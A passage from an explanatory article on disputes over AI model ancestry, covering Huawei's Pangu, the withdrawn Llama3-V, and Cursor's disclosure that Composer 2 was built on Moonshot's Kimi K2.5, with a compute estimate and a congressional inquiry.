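Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim within days. It said it had not based the model on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", and that Pangu was the first model of its kind trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the published code carried Alibaba copyright notices. The lab said it had used open-source code and followed the licences. As with Upstage, the notices are evidence about the code, not the weights.

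An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then posted an account alleging that a team inside Huawei had retrained other companies' models and presented them as its own. An insider's testimony could be better evidence than any correlation, but outsiders could not confirm who wrote the account.

The dispute was never settled. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the site where the group had published it, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Huawei did not hold a public session in response, as Upstage had, and no official had the job of deciding. Both models' weights were public, so a stricter comparison was possible in principle, although the two designs differ too much for the most exact tests. Early checkpoints from Huawei would have been more useful, because they would have shown whether its model began as random numbers or already resembled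 Qwen.

An unusual skill learned from private data can be more persuasive evidence than a smooth curve, because it is much harder to explain as coincidence. In an earlier case, from 2024, a small team with members from Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 noticed that Llama3-V could also read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo strips. They had taught their own model to do this with data they had never published, and the two models made many of the same mistakes. Two of Llama3-V's authors apologised and withdrew it.

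### What Cursor disclosed about Composer 2

The Composer 2 dispute involved no similarity score, because Cursor never published the weights. Doubts about the company's models had begun with the first Composer in October 2025. Willison noticed that Cursor did not state in its description whether it had trained the model from scratch, and that Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, was evasive when people asked.

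Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, describing it as the product of "continued pre-training of a base model" and reinforcement learning. This was accurate but omitted the name of the base model. A developer then routed the tool's traffic through a private server and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The discovery depended on an oversight, since according to VentureBeat, the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again.

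Cursor confirmed almost at once that it had built on Kimi. On 20 March, in a post that Dataconomy reproduced, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson gave the one-quarter figure for the base's share of the compute and wrote that Cursor was following the licence. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post. Moonshot confirmed the base and the commercial arrangement in a statement the same day.

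Later that month, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained the choice. Cursor had compared possible bases on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, how well they predicted its own code, and how efficiently it could run them. Rush also named the base in a post on the company's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*. But in a copy from early April, Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), still didn't name Kimi, though by then it mentioned the technical report.

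The admissions settled the question of ancestry, but the one-quarter figure is still only Cursor's claim, which an auditor could test. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then used about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives about 5.9 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of the total computing, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. On the chip used in the earlier examples, this would take 12 million chip-hours and cost about $34 million. Cursor used newer, faster chips, so it should have needed fewer hours, but a bill for a tenth of that computing would be hard to reconcile with its claim.

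In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They asked for its communications about whether and when to disclose the base model, and for any tests of that model for hidden flaws. They also asked what Anysphere was doing to tell users the "country of origin of every model processing their data", and to tell customers the nationality of each model's developer. The letter did not define country of origin. If the term means the developer's nationality, Anysphere could truthfully answer that Composer 2 is American, which is plainly not the answer the committees wanted. The committees could have avoided this problem by asking separately for the base model and its developer.

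Cursor was more open about the next version. Its launch announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, lists Kimi K2.5 as the base. The product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's own training. Since the base is the same, the compute Cursor used for its own training would have grown from three times the base's compute to almost six times.

According to the same page, Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch. If they keep its weights private, outsiders won't be able to compare them with Kimi's, and an internal model name is unlikely to leak again. Cursor could support the claim by letting an independent verifier replay the first few intervals of training from the random initial weights.
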